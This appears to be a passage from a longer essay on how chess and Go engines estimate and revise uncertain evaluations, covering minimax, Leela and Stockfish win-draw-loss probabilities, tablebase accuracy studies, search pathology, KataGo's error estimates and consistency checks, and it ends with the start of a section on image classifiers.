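A classical engine builds a small part of the tree by trying each of its moves, each reply, and so on until it has to stop. At the last positions it reaches, called leaves, an evaluation function gives a score without looking further ahead. Programmers used to write these functions by hand. The functions added up the values of the pieces and adjusted for features such as king safety. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12.

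The engine then carries the scores back up the tree using minimax, which assumes that White picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The leaves after A score +0.5 and +0.3 pawns, and those after B score −0.2 and +4.0. Black would answer A with the reply worth +0.3 and B with the reply worth −0.2, so White should play A.

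The engine could have reached this answer without calculating the +4.0. Once it has found that A is worth +0.3 and that one reply to B brings White down to −0.2, the other reply cannot make B the better move. Skipping such branches is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the result. In the best case it halves the exponent in the size of the search tree, which for chess would still leave about 10⁶² positions.

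Suppose the engine now looks one half-move further, to White's best follow-up in each line, and the four scores become +0.4, +3.1, +0.9 and +4.2. A is now worth +0.4 and B is worth +0.9, so the engine switches to B. The board hasn't changed and the engine has received no new data. It revised its earlier scores, which were estimates, by calculating further.

Chess engines routinely estimate the truth of logical claims. Stockfish's documentation describes how it searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, which is called iterative deepening. Stockfish also drops or shortens many lines that alpha-beta pruning would keep, because they look unpromising. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. At depth 50 that comes to roughly 640 million positions, which is feasible, whereas 35 moves at every turn would give about 10⁷⁷. As a result of dropping these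 lines, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would have found.

### Good's account of the score

A chess engine can give a position a score of +0.9 pawns even when no pawn has been captured, so the meaning of the score isn't obvious. I. J. Good proposed an answer in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977). A player with unlimited computing power would assign a probability of 1 to a win, a draw or a loss. A limited player has dynamic probabilities for these results, and the purpose of analyzing a position is to improve them.

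Good treated the evaluation as a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. This explains why it makes sense to add up the values of the pieces. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so each extra pawn multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. In his example a pawn triples the odds of winning against losing:

odds after = odds before × 3ᵐ

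Here m is the advantage in pawns. Starting from even odds, an extra pawn makes the odds 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of winning. If a bishop is worth 3.25 pawns, an extra bishop multiplies the odds by 3³·²⁵, or about 35.5, which gives about a 97% chance of winning.

The formula also deals with an objection to measuring advantage in pawns. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), by a developer of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, argues that pawns are an awkward unit because a second extra pawn usually decides the game, while going from ten extra pawns to eleven makes no difference. On Good's scale, the second pawn raises the chance of winning from 75% to 90%, and the eleventh raises it by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

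The percentages leave out draws, though, which matter a great deal in chess. Suppose White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a bare king. White can't lose, so the odds of winning rather than losing could be arbitrarily high. But if the black king reaches the corner where the pawn would promote, and the bishop can't move on squares of that corner's colour, the position is a draw. A player needs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss to describe such a position.

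Good's sum has the same weakness as the one for prime numbers, because it treats each piece as separate evidence even though a bishop's worth depends on the rest of the board. Search helps because it examines what the pieces can do in the current position.

### Policy, value and tree search

AlphaZero replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network that has two outputs. The policy gives the probability that each legal move is the one to play. The value is a number from −1 to 1, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw, and 1 a win. Given only the rules of chess, the network learns by playing against itself and adjusting its value output to predict each game's result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the Stockfish of the time.

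The program uses both outputs in a tree search made up of many short runs, called simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions searched so far after that move. P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations through the current position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of the moves that led there. The term after the plus sign is larger for moves that the policy rates as probable and moves that the search has tried relatively few times, and it shrinks as n grows.

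Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in an article also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, give an example from Leela, which follows AlphaZero's design. White has a king and queen against a king and queen, and one queen move, Qg1, wins, while another, Qa1, only draws. The policy slightly prefers the wrong move, with 0.1065 for Qa1 and 0.0974 for Qg1. But the network values the position after Qg1 at 0.3477 and the position after Qa1 at 0.0067. Suppose that c is 1.5 and that 16 simulations have run, one of them through each of these moves. The totals are then

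Qg1: 0.3477 + 1.5 × 0.0974 × 4/2 = 0.64

Qa1: 0.0067 + 1.5 × 0.1065 × 4/2 = 0.33

so of these two moves the search prefers Qg1. In the real search, Qg1 became the best-rated move after only a few simulations.

A single discovery can overturn a minimax score at once, because the score comes from one leaf at the end of the best line. An average includes all the earlier evaluations, so it approaches the value of the best line only as more simulations follow that line. In a pawn ending from the same study, the winning move had a lower average than a drawing move for well over a thousand simulations. Its average rose sharply at about 2,200 simulations, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela played the move from 2,700 on.

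### Win, draw and loss

A value of 0 from AlphaZero could mean either a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing with no chance of a draw. Leela's networks have therefore given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019. The developer's post illustrates the difference with two drawn games from an engine championship. In one, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela kept the probability of a draw below one half until move 50. In the other, Leela's probabilities indicated a dead draw from early on.

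The post also includes sample output from Leela, which gives a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss, and a score of 0.33 pawns. The expected result, counting a draw as half a win, is 0.557. The odds of winning against losing are 1.4 to 1, which is an advantage of 0.31 pawns on Good's scale. Leela calculates its pawn score differently, so the close agreement is partly luck.

Stockfish's developers redefined the pawn, the unit of the engine's score, so that it no longer measures material. According to the documentation, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw, with equal chances of winning and losing. The developers get these percentages by fitting curves to games that Stockfish has played against itself. Stockfish's *WDL model* explains that the percentages depend on the engine's evaluation and the move number, and that the 50% figure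 for +1.00 applies at move 32.

A post in the chess programming forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* describes two ways to define such a percentage. It could be how often the engine would beat itself from this exact position, but measuring that would take an unreasonable number of games, and something would have to make the games differ from one another. It is more practical to use how often the engine wins from positions that share certain features with this one, such as the same evaluation. Stockfish's percentages are of this second kind. They resemble the credence of 1/230 that a number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, which also comes from a frequency in a group, that of primes among numbers of about that size.

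### Perfect play or fallible players

An engine's evaluation can estimate the result of perfect play, which is a logical matter, or forecast a game between fallible players. Researchers and engine developers don't always mean the same one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes Leela's evaluation as the expected outcome "under optimal play". The true outcome under optimal play is always a win, a draw or a loss, so on this reading any other value can only express uncertainty about a logical fact. But Leela's network learned its evaluations from games between imperfect copies of itself, which makes them forecasts. According to Stockfish's documentation, its percentages depend on the opponent and the time limit. The curves behind them come from games with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds a move, and the developers expect the curves to change as the engine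 improves.

Leela's users can enter the ratings of two players, and Leela adjusts its win, draw and loss percentages, assuming that weaker players make more mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes this feature, along with a setting that controls how far the evaluation should be "objective" rather than "realistic". Entering low ratings doesn't weaken the search, which still finds combinations that the players would miss. Two users could therefore run the same search on the same position and see different chances of a win because they entered different ratings. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) adds that a given rating gap matters less when the assumed players are stronger. One would expect this if the forecast approaches the claim about perfect play as mistakes disappear.

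People's results can differ consistently from an engine's evaluation. In the preprint *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, which has not been peer reviewed, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality. These positions came up about 16 million times in a sample of games played on the website Lichess in October 2025. Park calculated how far the results from each position departed from what the players' ratings predicted, separately for two groups that shared no accounts. A position's departure in one group predicted its departure in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 0 would mean the departure was noise and 1 would mean it carried over in full.

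The departures are small, typically about two percentage points, and Park doesn't claim that the positions cause them. Players who choose a certain opening may play it better than their ratings suggest. Still, an evaluation of "equal" doesn't guarantee equal results between people, even if it is right about perfect play.

If two deterministic chess engines play each other, and each stops its search for a move after a fixed number of positions, their code and the starting position determine the result. Anyone with enough computing power could work it out, so a forecast of the result is a logical claim. If the engines play with a clock, small differences in hardware speed can change a move, so some of the uncertainty is empirical.

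### Engines against the tablebases

Researchers can check how well an engine estimates the claim about perfect play in positions with few pieces, because the right answers are known. Programmers build the piles from Kalmár's definition by starting at the checkmates and working backwards, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls retrograde analysis. This produces endgame tablebases, which list the exact value of every position they cover. Researchers have used the same method to solve all of checkers. For chess, the tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and revoof announced the first free set in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on Lichess.

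Stockfish's scores distinguish estimates from known results. When it enters a position that the tablebases list as won, it reports a score of 200.00. A score of 199.50 means it has found a forced way to reach such a position in 25 moves. This distinction is close to Good's rule that a reasoner must become certain of a claim once it has seen that the claim is entailed, and only then.

With the tablebases as an answer key, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on all the non-trivial endings with three or four pieces. They counted a mistake whenever the chosen move turned a win into something less or a draw into a loss. They used a weak network from early in training and a strong one, each both by its policy alone and with a search of 400 simulations. Adding up their figures for the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million positions, gives:

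| | Policy alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 mistakes (10%) | 171,936 mistakes (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 mistakes (0.23%) | 714 mistakes (0.003%) |

For both networks, search removed more than nine in ten mistakes. Exact calculation must explain some of this, since a search that reaches checkmate doesn't need an estimate, but it can't explain all of it. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), a talk on this work, reports that a small search removed every mistake at decision depths below 35. For a winning position, the decision depth is the number of half-moves to mate with best play. A few hundred simulations can't cover every line of play leading to a mate 30 half-moves away, so the network's values must be steering the search towards positions that really are better.

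When Leela calculated for longer on the same positions, its choices came closer to the truth. This is good evidence that it passes the tests of making graded estimates and revising them by computation.

Stockfish improves in the same way. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines without search on endings with three to five pieces. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. On the four sets of positions also tested with a search of up to 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes. However, the study set both engines to a rating of 2850, and some rating lists have put Stockfish above 4000, so the results may understate Stockfish's strength.

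More computation doesn't always help. In one rook-and-pawn ending, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's network valued the position after the drawing move at 0.91 and the positions after the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39. The search kept choosing the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. In other positions, the policy alone chose the correct move, but a small search switched to a wrong one because the values it averaged were wrong. Deeper search eventually fixed such errors in the chess endings that the researchers followed up.

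More search didn't fix such errors in Go. Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up instead of emptying, but some endgames split into separate regions that an exact solver can handle one at a time. The 2024 talk includes an endgame in which only one move wins. KataGo, a program of the AlphaZero type, searched up to 200,000 positions without finding it and kept estimating its chance of winning at 30–34%, when the correct figure for perfect play is 100%. Repeatedly doubling the search brought only small and inconsistent gains across the group's Go problems.

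### Calibrated about which claim?

KataGo's estimate of 30–34% may be a sensible forecast, even though it looks like a bad error, because a program that can't find the only winning move will often lose from a won position.

Stockfish's percentages should be well calibrated as forecasts of its own games, because the developers fitted them to the results of such games. The calibration comes from the developers' curves as much as from the engine. It still counts, since a person who learns from experience that they are right nine times in ten when they feel "almost certain" has done something similar. But it only holds for conditions like those of the test games.

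Calibration about perfect play is much less certain, and the tablebase studies don't measure it. They score moves, and an engine can choose the right move even when its values are badly wrong. An engine that rated every winning move at 0.2 and every drawing move at 0.1 would never miss a win. Haque, Wei and Müller list the accuracy of Leela's values as a subject for future work. Their case studies compare values with the truth, but they picked those positions because something had gone wrong in them.

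The same caution applies to engines' famous failures on chess puzzles. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions of a composed puzzle that contains a forced checkmate, and still put the chance of winning at 5.9%. About one in seventeen of the claims that a calibrated reasoner rates at 5.9% should turn out to be true. Puzzle composers look for exactly those cases, so even a perfectly calibrated engine would look badly calibrated on a collection of puzzles.

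For a proper test, researchers would take a large random sample of positions with seven pieces or fewer from real games, switch off the engine's access to the tablebases, and record its probability of a win after a fixed amount of search. They would then check whether about 70% of the positions it rates at 0.7 are theoretical wins. Repeating the test with more search would show whether the probabilities move towards 1 for theoretical wins and towards 0 for other positions.

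Without such a test, one can still ask how far a calibrated forecast could be from a calibrated credence about perfect play. Take a group of positions that are all theoretical wins or draws for White, and from which White wins half the games. Let c be the share of theoretical wins. If the players never make mistakes, c is 0.5. If they win only 80% of the theoretical wins, and also win 10% of the theoretical draws because the opponent slips, then

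0.8c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.5

and c is about 0.57. For players this good, the forecast of 50% would be off by seven points as a credence about perfect play. For weaker players the gap could be much larger, in either direction.

According to Stockfish's documentation, top engines of similar strength draw nearly all their games from balanced openings. If Stockfish plays almost as accurately from less balanced positions, about half of the positions it scores at +1.00 are theoretical wins, and its forecast is also a fair estimate of the probability that a logical claim is true, namely that the position is a theoretical win. I am less confident in that assumption about accuracy than in the rest of the argument. Positions near +1.00 lie on the border between a draw and a win, where a single mistake changes the result and even a very strong engine is most likely to make one.

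## How well do game programs handle errors in their own estimates?

A program that estimates who is winning should allow for the estimate being wrong. Minimax, the rule that classical engines use to carry scores back up the tree, instead treats the score of each leaf as the exact value of that position.

### Overrating the best-scored move

Suppose a player has ten equally good moves, each with a true value of 0.5, meaning that it would score half the points over many games. The program's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Minimax introduces a bias by picking the highest estimate, which belongs to the move with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about 0.65, which is about 0.15 too high.

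The error does no harm here, because the ten moves are equally good. But suppose the program has also searched an eleventh move, so thoroughly that its score of 0.6 is almost exactly right. This is the best move, yet the program rejects it whenever any of the other ten scores above 0.6, which happens 82% of the time.

A Bayesian would mark down each high score according to how unreliable it is. If the true values of moves also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, then half the variance in the scores comes from error, and a move that scores 0.15 above average is probably only about 0.075 above it. This correction requires an estimate of how large the program's errors are, which a single number for each position doesn't provide.

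Minimax picks the highest score on the program's turn, which biases the result upward, and the lowest score on the opponent's turn, which biases it downward, so the two effects partly cancel. A bias that is the same for every move doesn't change which move the program chooses. The bias does harm when the program compares lines that differ in how many options they contain or in how reliable their scores are.

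Scores can also change systematically with search depth. *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017) reports that as a well-known chess program searched deeper, its scores tended to rise for won positions and fall for lost ones. Scores from shallow and deep searches are therefore not directly comparable.

This drift isn't necessarily a flaw, because a calibrated reasoner's credences also move towards 1 for true claims and towards 0 for false ones as it calculates. A drift in the average score over all positions, won and lost, would be more worrying, because a program that could predict it should already have adjusted its scores.

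### When deeper search makes play worse

In some games, searching deeper leads to worse moves, an effect researchers call search pathology. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Nau and Beal discovered the effect independently.

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated the pathology in a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search. The players start with a large square grid in which each square contains a random 1 or 0. The first player cuts the grid in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player cuts what remains in half horizontally and throws one half away. They take turns until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins, and otherwise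 the other player does.

With equal numbers of 1s and 0s, the player who moves last can force a win on almost any large board. Nau therefore gave each square a 38.2% chance of containing a 1, which leaves both players a reasonable chance of winning on a board of any size. His evaluation function counted the 1s, since a board with more of them is more likely to be a win for the player who moves last.

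Errors could build up in such a game. Suppose that an evaluation function misclassifies 10% of won positions and 10% of lost ones, independently. If the last mover is to play and both options lose, minimax has a 19% chance of wrongly scoring the position as a win, because misclassifying either option is enough. The opposite mistake has only about a 7% chance at this step, because the last mover needs only one winning option. The roles reverse on the opponent's turn. After one move by each side, minimax misclassifies about 14% of positions of each kind, and after two moves by each side it misclassifies 18% of the won positions and 20% of the lost ones.

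In this calculation the function is equally unreliable everywhere, but Nau's real evaluation function became much more accurate towards the end of the game. For example, when the last mover has to choose between two squares, a single 1 guarantees a win. This might seem to make deeper search worthwhile.

Nau calculated how often a player would choose correctly between a winning option and a losing one. With seven or fewer moves left, deeper search tended to help. As games got longer than that, deeper search more often made the choice worse, unless it nearly reached the end of the game. He could calculate this only for games of up to 15 moves, but a simulation agreed with the results.

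Chess programs rarely have this problem. Zuckerman and colleagues note that in all popular games, programs that searched deeper almost always played better. A likely reason is that neighbouring chess positions resemble each other. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead two moves later, whereas in Pearl's game the value of each square is independent of the squares beside it. When Nau devised a version of the game in which neighbouring squares tend to be alike, the pathology disappeared. He and others later emphasized that the number of moves available at each turn and how finely the evaluation function distinguishes positions also matter.

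Nau (1983) investigated an alternative to minimax that treats scores as probabilities and multiplies them. Suppose White can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program estimates a 0.6 chance that White's position is won after either reply to A, and chances of 0.55 and 1 after the two replies to B. Minimax compares the lowest estimate for each move, so it chooses A. But a move wins only if both positions after it are won, because the opponent can pick either one. If the positions are independent, the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for A and 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for B, so White should play B.

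Multiplying has the opposite weakness in chess. It treats the positions after two replies as independent, when they may be won or lost for the same reason, such as an extra rook. To handle its errors properly, a program would need to account for how they are related as well as how large they are.

A commenter on *Applications of logical uncertainty* argues that search pathology must come from a failure to update correctly on evidence, because it shouldn't occur from a Bayesian point of view. This seems right, since a Bayesian can always ignore free information, so by its own estimate the information can't make its decisions worse on average. Scores from deeper searches are still evidence about who is winning, but minimax misuses them by treating them as facts.

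### Deciding what to search

A program that estimated the uncertainty in its scores could use those estimates to decide what to calculate next. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about which calculations to do, in *Principles of Metareasoning* and other papers. Their theory treats a calculation as an action like any other, which a program should do if its value of computation is positive.

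Suppose a program scores move A at 0.55 and move B at 0.50. Further search of B will change its score to 0.62 or 0.38, with equal chance. If the score rises, the program switches to B, and if it falls, the program keeps A. The expected score of the chosen move is then

0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.585

Without the search, the program would play A, with an expected value of 0.55. The search can raise that value by up to 0.035, so the program should search if using the time would lower the value by less than that.

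The two possible scores for B must average 0.50, B's current score, because a program that expected further search to raise a score should raise it immediately. The search's value comes from the spread between the two scores. If the search could only move B to 0.54 or 0.46, the program would play A in either case, and the search would have no value.

Judging calculations one at a time can make a program stop too soon, though. Suppose each step of search moves B up or down by 0.04, with equal chance. The first step can't change the decision. But after two steps B has a one-in-four chance of reaching 0.58, which beats A by 0.03, so the two steps together are worth 0.0075. Finding the best plan would require considering every sequence of calculations, which could easily take longer than solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore relied on simplifications, such as considering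 one step at a time.

AlphaZero chooses its next simulation by a cruder rule, which doesn't consider whether the result could change its final choice of move. Rules of this kind come from the study of slot machines, where a gambler has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one found so far. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell, Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) objects to this model of search because a gambler collects a payout on every try, while a simulation matters only through its effect on the move finally played.

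Eric Baum and Warren Smith treated uncertainty more fully in *A Bayesian Approach to Relevance in Game Playing* (1997). Their evaluation function gives each position a probability distribution over the values that further search might reveal, rather than a single number. Their program combines these distributions up the tree, then expands the leaves that matter most to the choice of move.

Their approach can give a different answer from minimax even when every average is correct. Suppose a move leads to a position where White will have two options. Each currently has an average score of 0.5, but further search will put it at 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chance and independently of the other. Minimax applied to the averages gives 0.5. By the time White has to choose, however, the program will have searched further and can pick whichever option turned out better. There is a three-in-four chance that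 at least one is worth 0.6, so the position is worth

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

Such methods are still unusual. In *Applications of logical uncertainty*, a commenter who works on the subject calls them badly underrepresented in search, and thinks this isn't because they are unsuitable. One obstacle is that they do more bookkeeping per position than alpha-beta search, and a program can often gain more by using that time to examine more positions.

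### KataGo's estimate of its own error

KataGo, the Go program whose endgame mistakes appeared in the last section, estimates how far wrong its own evaluations are likely to be. According to its documentation, its neural network produces this estimate along with each evaluation. KataGo has used the estimate to guide its search since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021.

KataGo's network learns to predict its own errors from games the program plays against itself. During training, the program compares the network's short-term forecast for a position with the values that search produced over roughly the next six turns, and the network learns to predict the square of the difference. The developer reports that the predicted error is low in calm positions, rises sharply when a fight breaks out and falls again once the fight is resolved.

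When KataGo averages evaluations during search, it gives less weight to those with a larger predicted error. Suppose one evaluation is 0.70 with a predicted error of 0.05, and another is 0.40 with a predicted error of 0.15. A plain average would be 0.55. If the weights are inversely proportional to the errors, the first evaluation counts three times as much as the second, and the average is 0.625. KataGo also limits how much weight a single evaluation can have, in case its predicted error is too low.

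The same release also made KataGo adjust the constant c in AlphaZero's formula, which controls how widely it searches, according to how much the results vary at each point in the tree. The search spreads out where results vary widely, because a move that looks bad at first may still turn out to be best, and concentrates on the leading moves where results barely vary.

Together, the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release, or about 50 points stronger than that release with its constant tuned as well as possible. A 50-point lead in Elo, a measure of playing strength, corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. The gain is modest, but it shows that representing uncertainty can improve a narrow program's decisions.

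KataGo also corrects for systematic errors it finds while searching. The network might overrate the same local tactic in many branches of the tree. KataGo groups positions by the last two moves and the pattern of stones around the most recent move, then measures how far the network's evaluations in each group differ from the results of deeper search. It subtracts 35% of the average difference from the network's evaluations in that group. For example, if the network has been overrating a tactic by 0.10, KataGo lowers an evaluation of 0.65 in another branch to 0.615. The developer estimates the gain at 30 to 60 Elo points.

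In 2023, KataGo gained a second policy, trained mainly on positions where a player did much better than the network predicted, relative to its predicted error. This policy suggests moves that will probably fail but would be very good if they worked. It adds about 40 to 90 Elo points, although the developer isn't sure why. One possible reason he gives is that the search checks more thoroughly for tactics the network has missed. That would fit the idea of using computation where it might change a decision.

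A program's uncertainty can also help decide which positions it trains on. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, presented in 2025, proposes branching extra training games from positions where the program is most uncertain.

All of KataGo's error estimates compare the network with KataGo's own search, not with perfect play. If the network and the search both misjudge a position for the next six turns, the training data contain no sign of an error. The network can then learn to output low uncertainty for an evaluation that is completely wrong.

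### Consistency checks on chess engines

Researchers can find some errors without knowing the right answer by comparing a program's answers to related questions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr did this with Leela Chess Zero in 2023. They used four relations between positions that a novice could verify:

- If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change who is winning.
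- Swapping the two sides, so that White has Black's position and Black has White's, doesn't change the value for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after that move.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave its evaluation about the same.

The first check used 200,000 positions without pawns, which were generated because such positions are rare in real games. The last three used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the range.

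| Check | Differences above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Most disagreements were small, but a few were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

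Leela probably did so well when the sides were swapped because its network always receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, which makes the two inputs nearly identical. This result comes from the program's design and shows little about its ability to recognize related positions.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr also searched for failures deliberately. They started with random positions without pawns, kept those whose estimates differed most between rotated boards, and altered and recombined them over many generations. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases, while the deliberate search found them in 0.2% to 0.5%, depending on the run. A low average failure rate can therefore be a poor guide to how often an opponent could find a failure.

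Some of the four checks test coherence more cleanly than others. When Leela evaluates the position after its recommended move, it starts a new search one half-move further into the game. A changed evaluation may therefore be a legitimate revision after more calculation, as when someone becomes more confident that a number is prime after testing another divisor. The drop from 68% to 0% was a bad misjudgment followed by a correct revision. Rotating the board is a cleaner test because the program does the same amount of calculation on both versions, so its evaluations should match.

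The study also found inconsistencies in Stockfish 15.1, but the two engines' figures aren't directly comparable. Stockfish reports a certain win once the probability of winning is high enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. Stockfish's rule exaggerates the differences between its evaluations.

More recent work suggests Stockfish's inconsistencies matter less than they first seemed to. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated a separate 2023 study by Méndez and colleagues, which had reported many inconsistencies in Stockfish 15. That study used a search depth of only 10 half-moves, and its positions included randomly generated ones and chess puzzles. Martin and colleagues got similar results under the same conditions, with Stockfish's evaluations of a position and its mirror image differing by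 more than a pawn in about 10% of cases.

They then tested about 21,000 positions from games on Lichess at a depth of 20. Evaluation differences of more than 0.3 pawns between a position and its left-to-right mirror image almost disappeared. The improvement came from combining deeper search with realistic positions, as greater depth on the original set of positions increased the failures for mirror images. In a separate sample of 200 realistic positions, the researchers always found a depth beyond which the inconsistencies stopped.

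Most of the discrepancies at depth 10 came from the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. This order affects which unpromising lines Stockfish cuts short, and flipping the board changes it. When Martin and colleagues forced the order to match, 95% of the discrepancies between random positions and their mirror images disappeared, as did 64% of those for Lichess positions.

At depth 20, matching the order removed only 10% and 5% of the differences entirely, although about half became smaller than 0.4 pawns. The order therefore explains less of the inconsistency in deep searches than in shallow ones. The researchers call the inconsistency "a feature, not a bug", since fixing the order would slow the engine without making it play noticeably better. That is sensible for the software, but two different evaluations of the same position can't both be right. The study covered only Stockfish,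 so it doesn't show whether newer versions of Leela do better on the checks from 2023.

### Opponents who look for mistakes

Go provides more serious examples, because errors there have led programs to lose games. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee Sedol played an unexpected 78th move and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote at the time that AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% on move 79. The estimate didn't fall sharply until move 87.

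Researchers have since trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo. These programs win by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo misjudges, and a human expert can copy the method. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including such positions in its training games.

The repair only partly worked. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested versions of KataGo with much more of this training. One new adversary beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games by exploiting a different weakness, although it won less often when KataGo searched more. Another version of the attack still worked on a network from May 2024. These results are more than two years old and don't show how vulnerable current networks are.

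A program that is well calibrated in ordinary games can still be badly calibrated against an opponent who exploits its errors. Suppose a program misjudges one position in ten thousand, and its probabilities are otherwise excellent. Over ordinary games it will look almost perfectly calibrated. But if an opponent can reach one of the misjudged positions at will, the program will be wrong in nearly every game against that opponent, even though it misjudges the same positions as before.

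### Approximation error or a missing ability?

A person who understands why rotating a board without pawns doesn't change the position's value can apply this rule to every such board. Leela has no representation of the rule, so its network has to learn from examples that each position is worth the same as its rotated versions, and it learns this imperfectly. On this view, the failures show that the program has only a very good substitute for logical reasoning.

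The failures become rarer as Leela searches more positions, which suggests ordinary approximation error. When Leela searched a single position, 32.9% of its evaluations changed by more than 0.1 after its recommended move. The figure was 2.6% with 400 positions and 0.5% with 3,200. Only the amount of calculation changed, so the failures can't come entirely from an ability that the program lacks.

However, failures decline slowly as search increases. Searching eight times as many positions (3,200 instead of 400) reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. If that rate continued, a hundredfold reduction would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search. Someone who knew the rule about rotated boards could remove those failures at once.

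A programmer who knew no more about reasoning than Leela's developers do could make its evaluations of rotated and reflected boards agree. A board has eight versions, counting rotations and reflections, and the engine could evaluate all eight and use the average. This would take eight times as much computing and make the evaluations agree exactly. It would be odd to say that averaging gave the engine the ability to reason about logic, so it is also hard to treat the original disagreement as proof that the engine lacked that ability. An engine may play better if it spends the same computing on a deeper search of one version.

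It is also debatable whether the rotated boards make Leela incoherent by the standard for limited reasoners. A limited reasoner's credences have to agree only with the logical relations it has recognized, and Leela has never recognized this one. The same defense would cover a person who had never thought about rotating a chessboard. But anyone who uses it concedes something to the critic, because recognizing how claims are related is a large part of reasoning about them.

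KataGo's correction for systematic errors comes closest to this, because search results in one branch change its estimates for similar positions in others. However, its developer decided in advance which positions count as similar, and the program can't add new kinds of similarity during a game. A Go player who loses to an unfamiliar trick can often work out why it succeeded and watch for it in the next game, whereas KataGo's developers had to add positions showing such tricks to its training.

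## Does an object recogniser face logical uncertainty, or only uncertainty about the world?

An object recogniser's uncertainty is mostly about the world, but some of it is logical. The pixels of a photograph don't always determine what it shows, in the way that the rules of chess determine who is winning from any position. A blurred picture of a small animal may fit a cat and a dog about equally well, and no amount of calculation will decide between them. The logical uncertainty arises because working out how likely a cat is, given the pixels, is a calculation that nobody can carry out exactly.

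### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a neural network that receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel. Layer after layer of simple arithmetic turns these numbers into one score for each label the network knows, such as "cat" or "bus". The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^(score of that label) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

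Suppose a picture gets a score of 4.0 for "cat", 1.3 for "dog" and 0 for "bird". Raising e to these powers gives 54.6, 3.7 and 1, which add up to 59.3. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02.

Training pushes the network's output probabilities towards real frequencies. The usual penalty for each training picture is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. If 70% of the pictures that look like a given picture are labelled "cat", the average penalty across them is lowest when the network outputs 0.70 for "cat".

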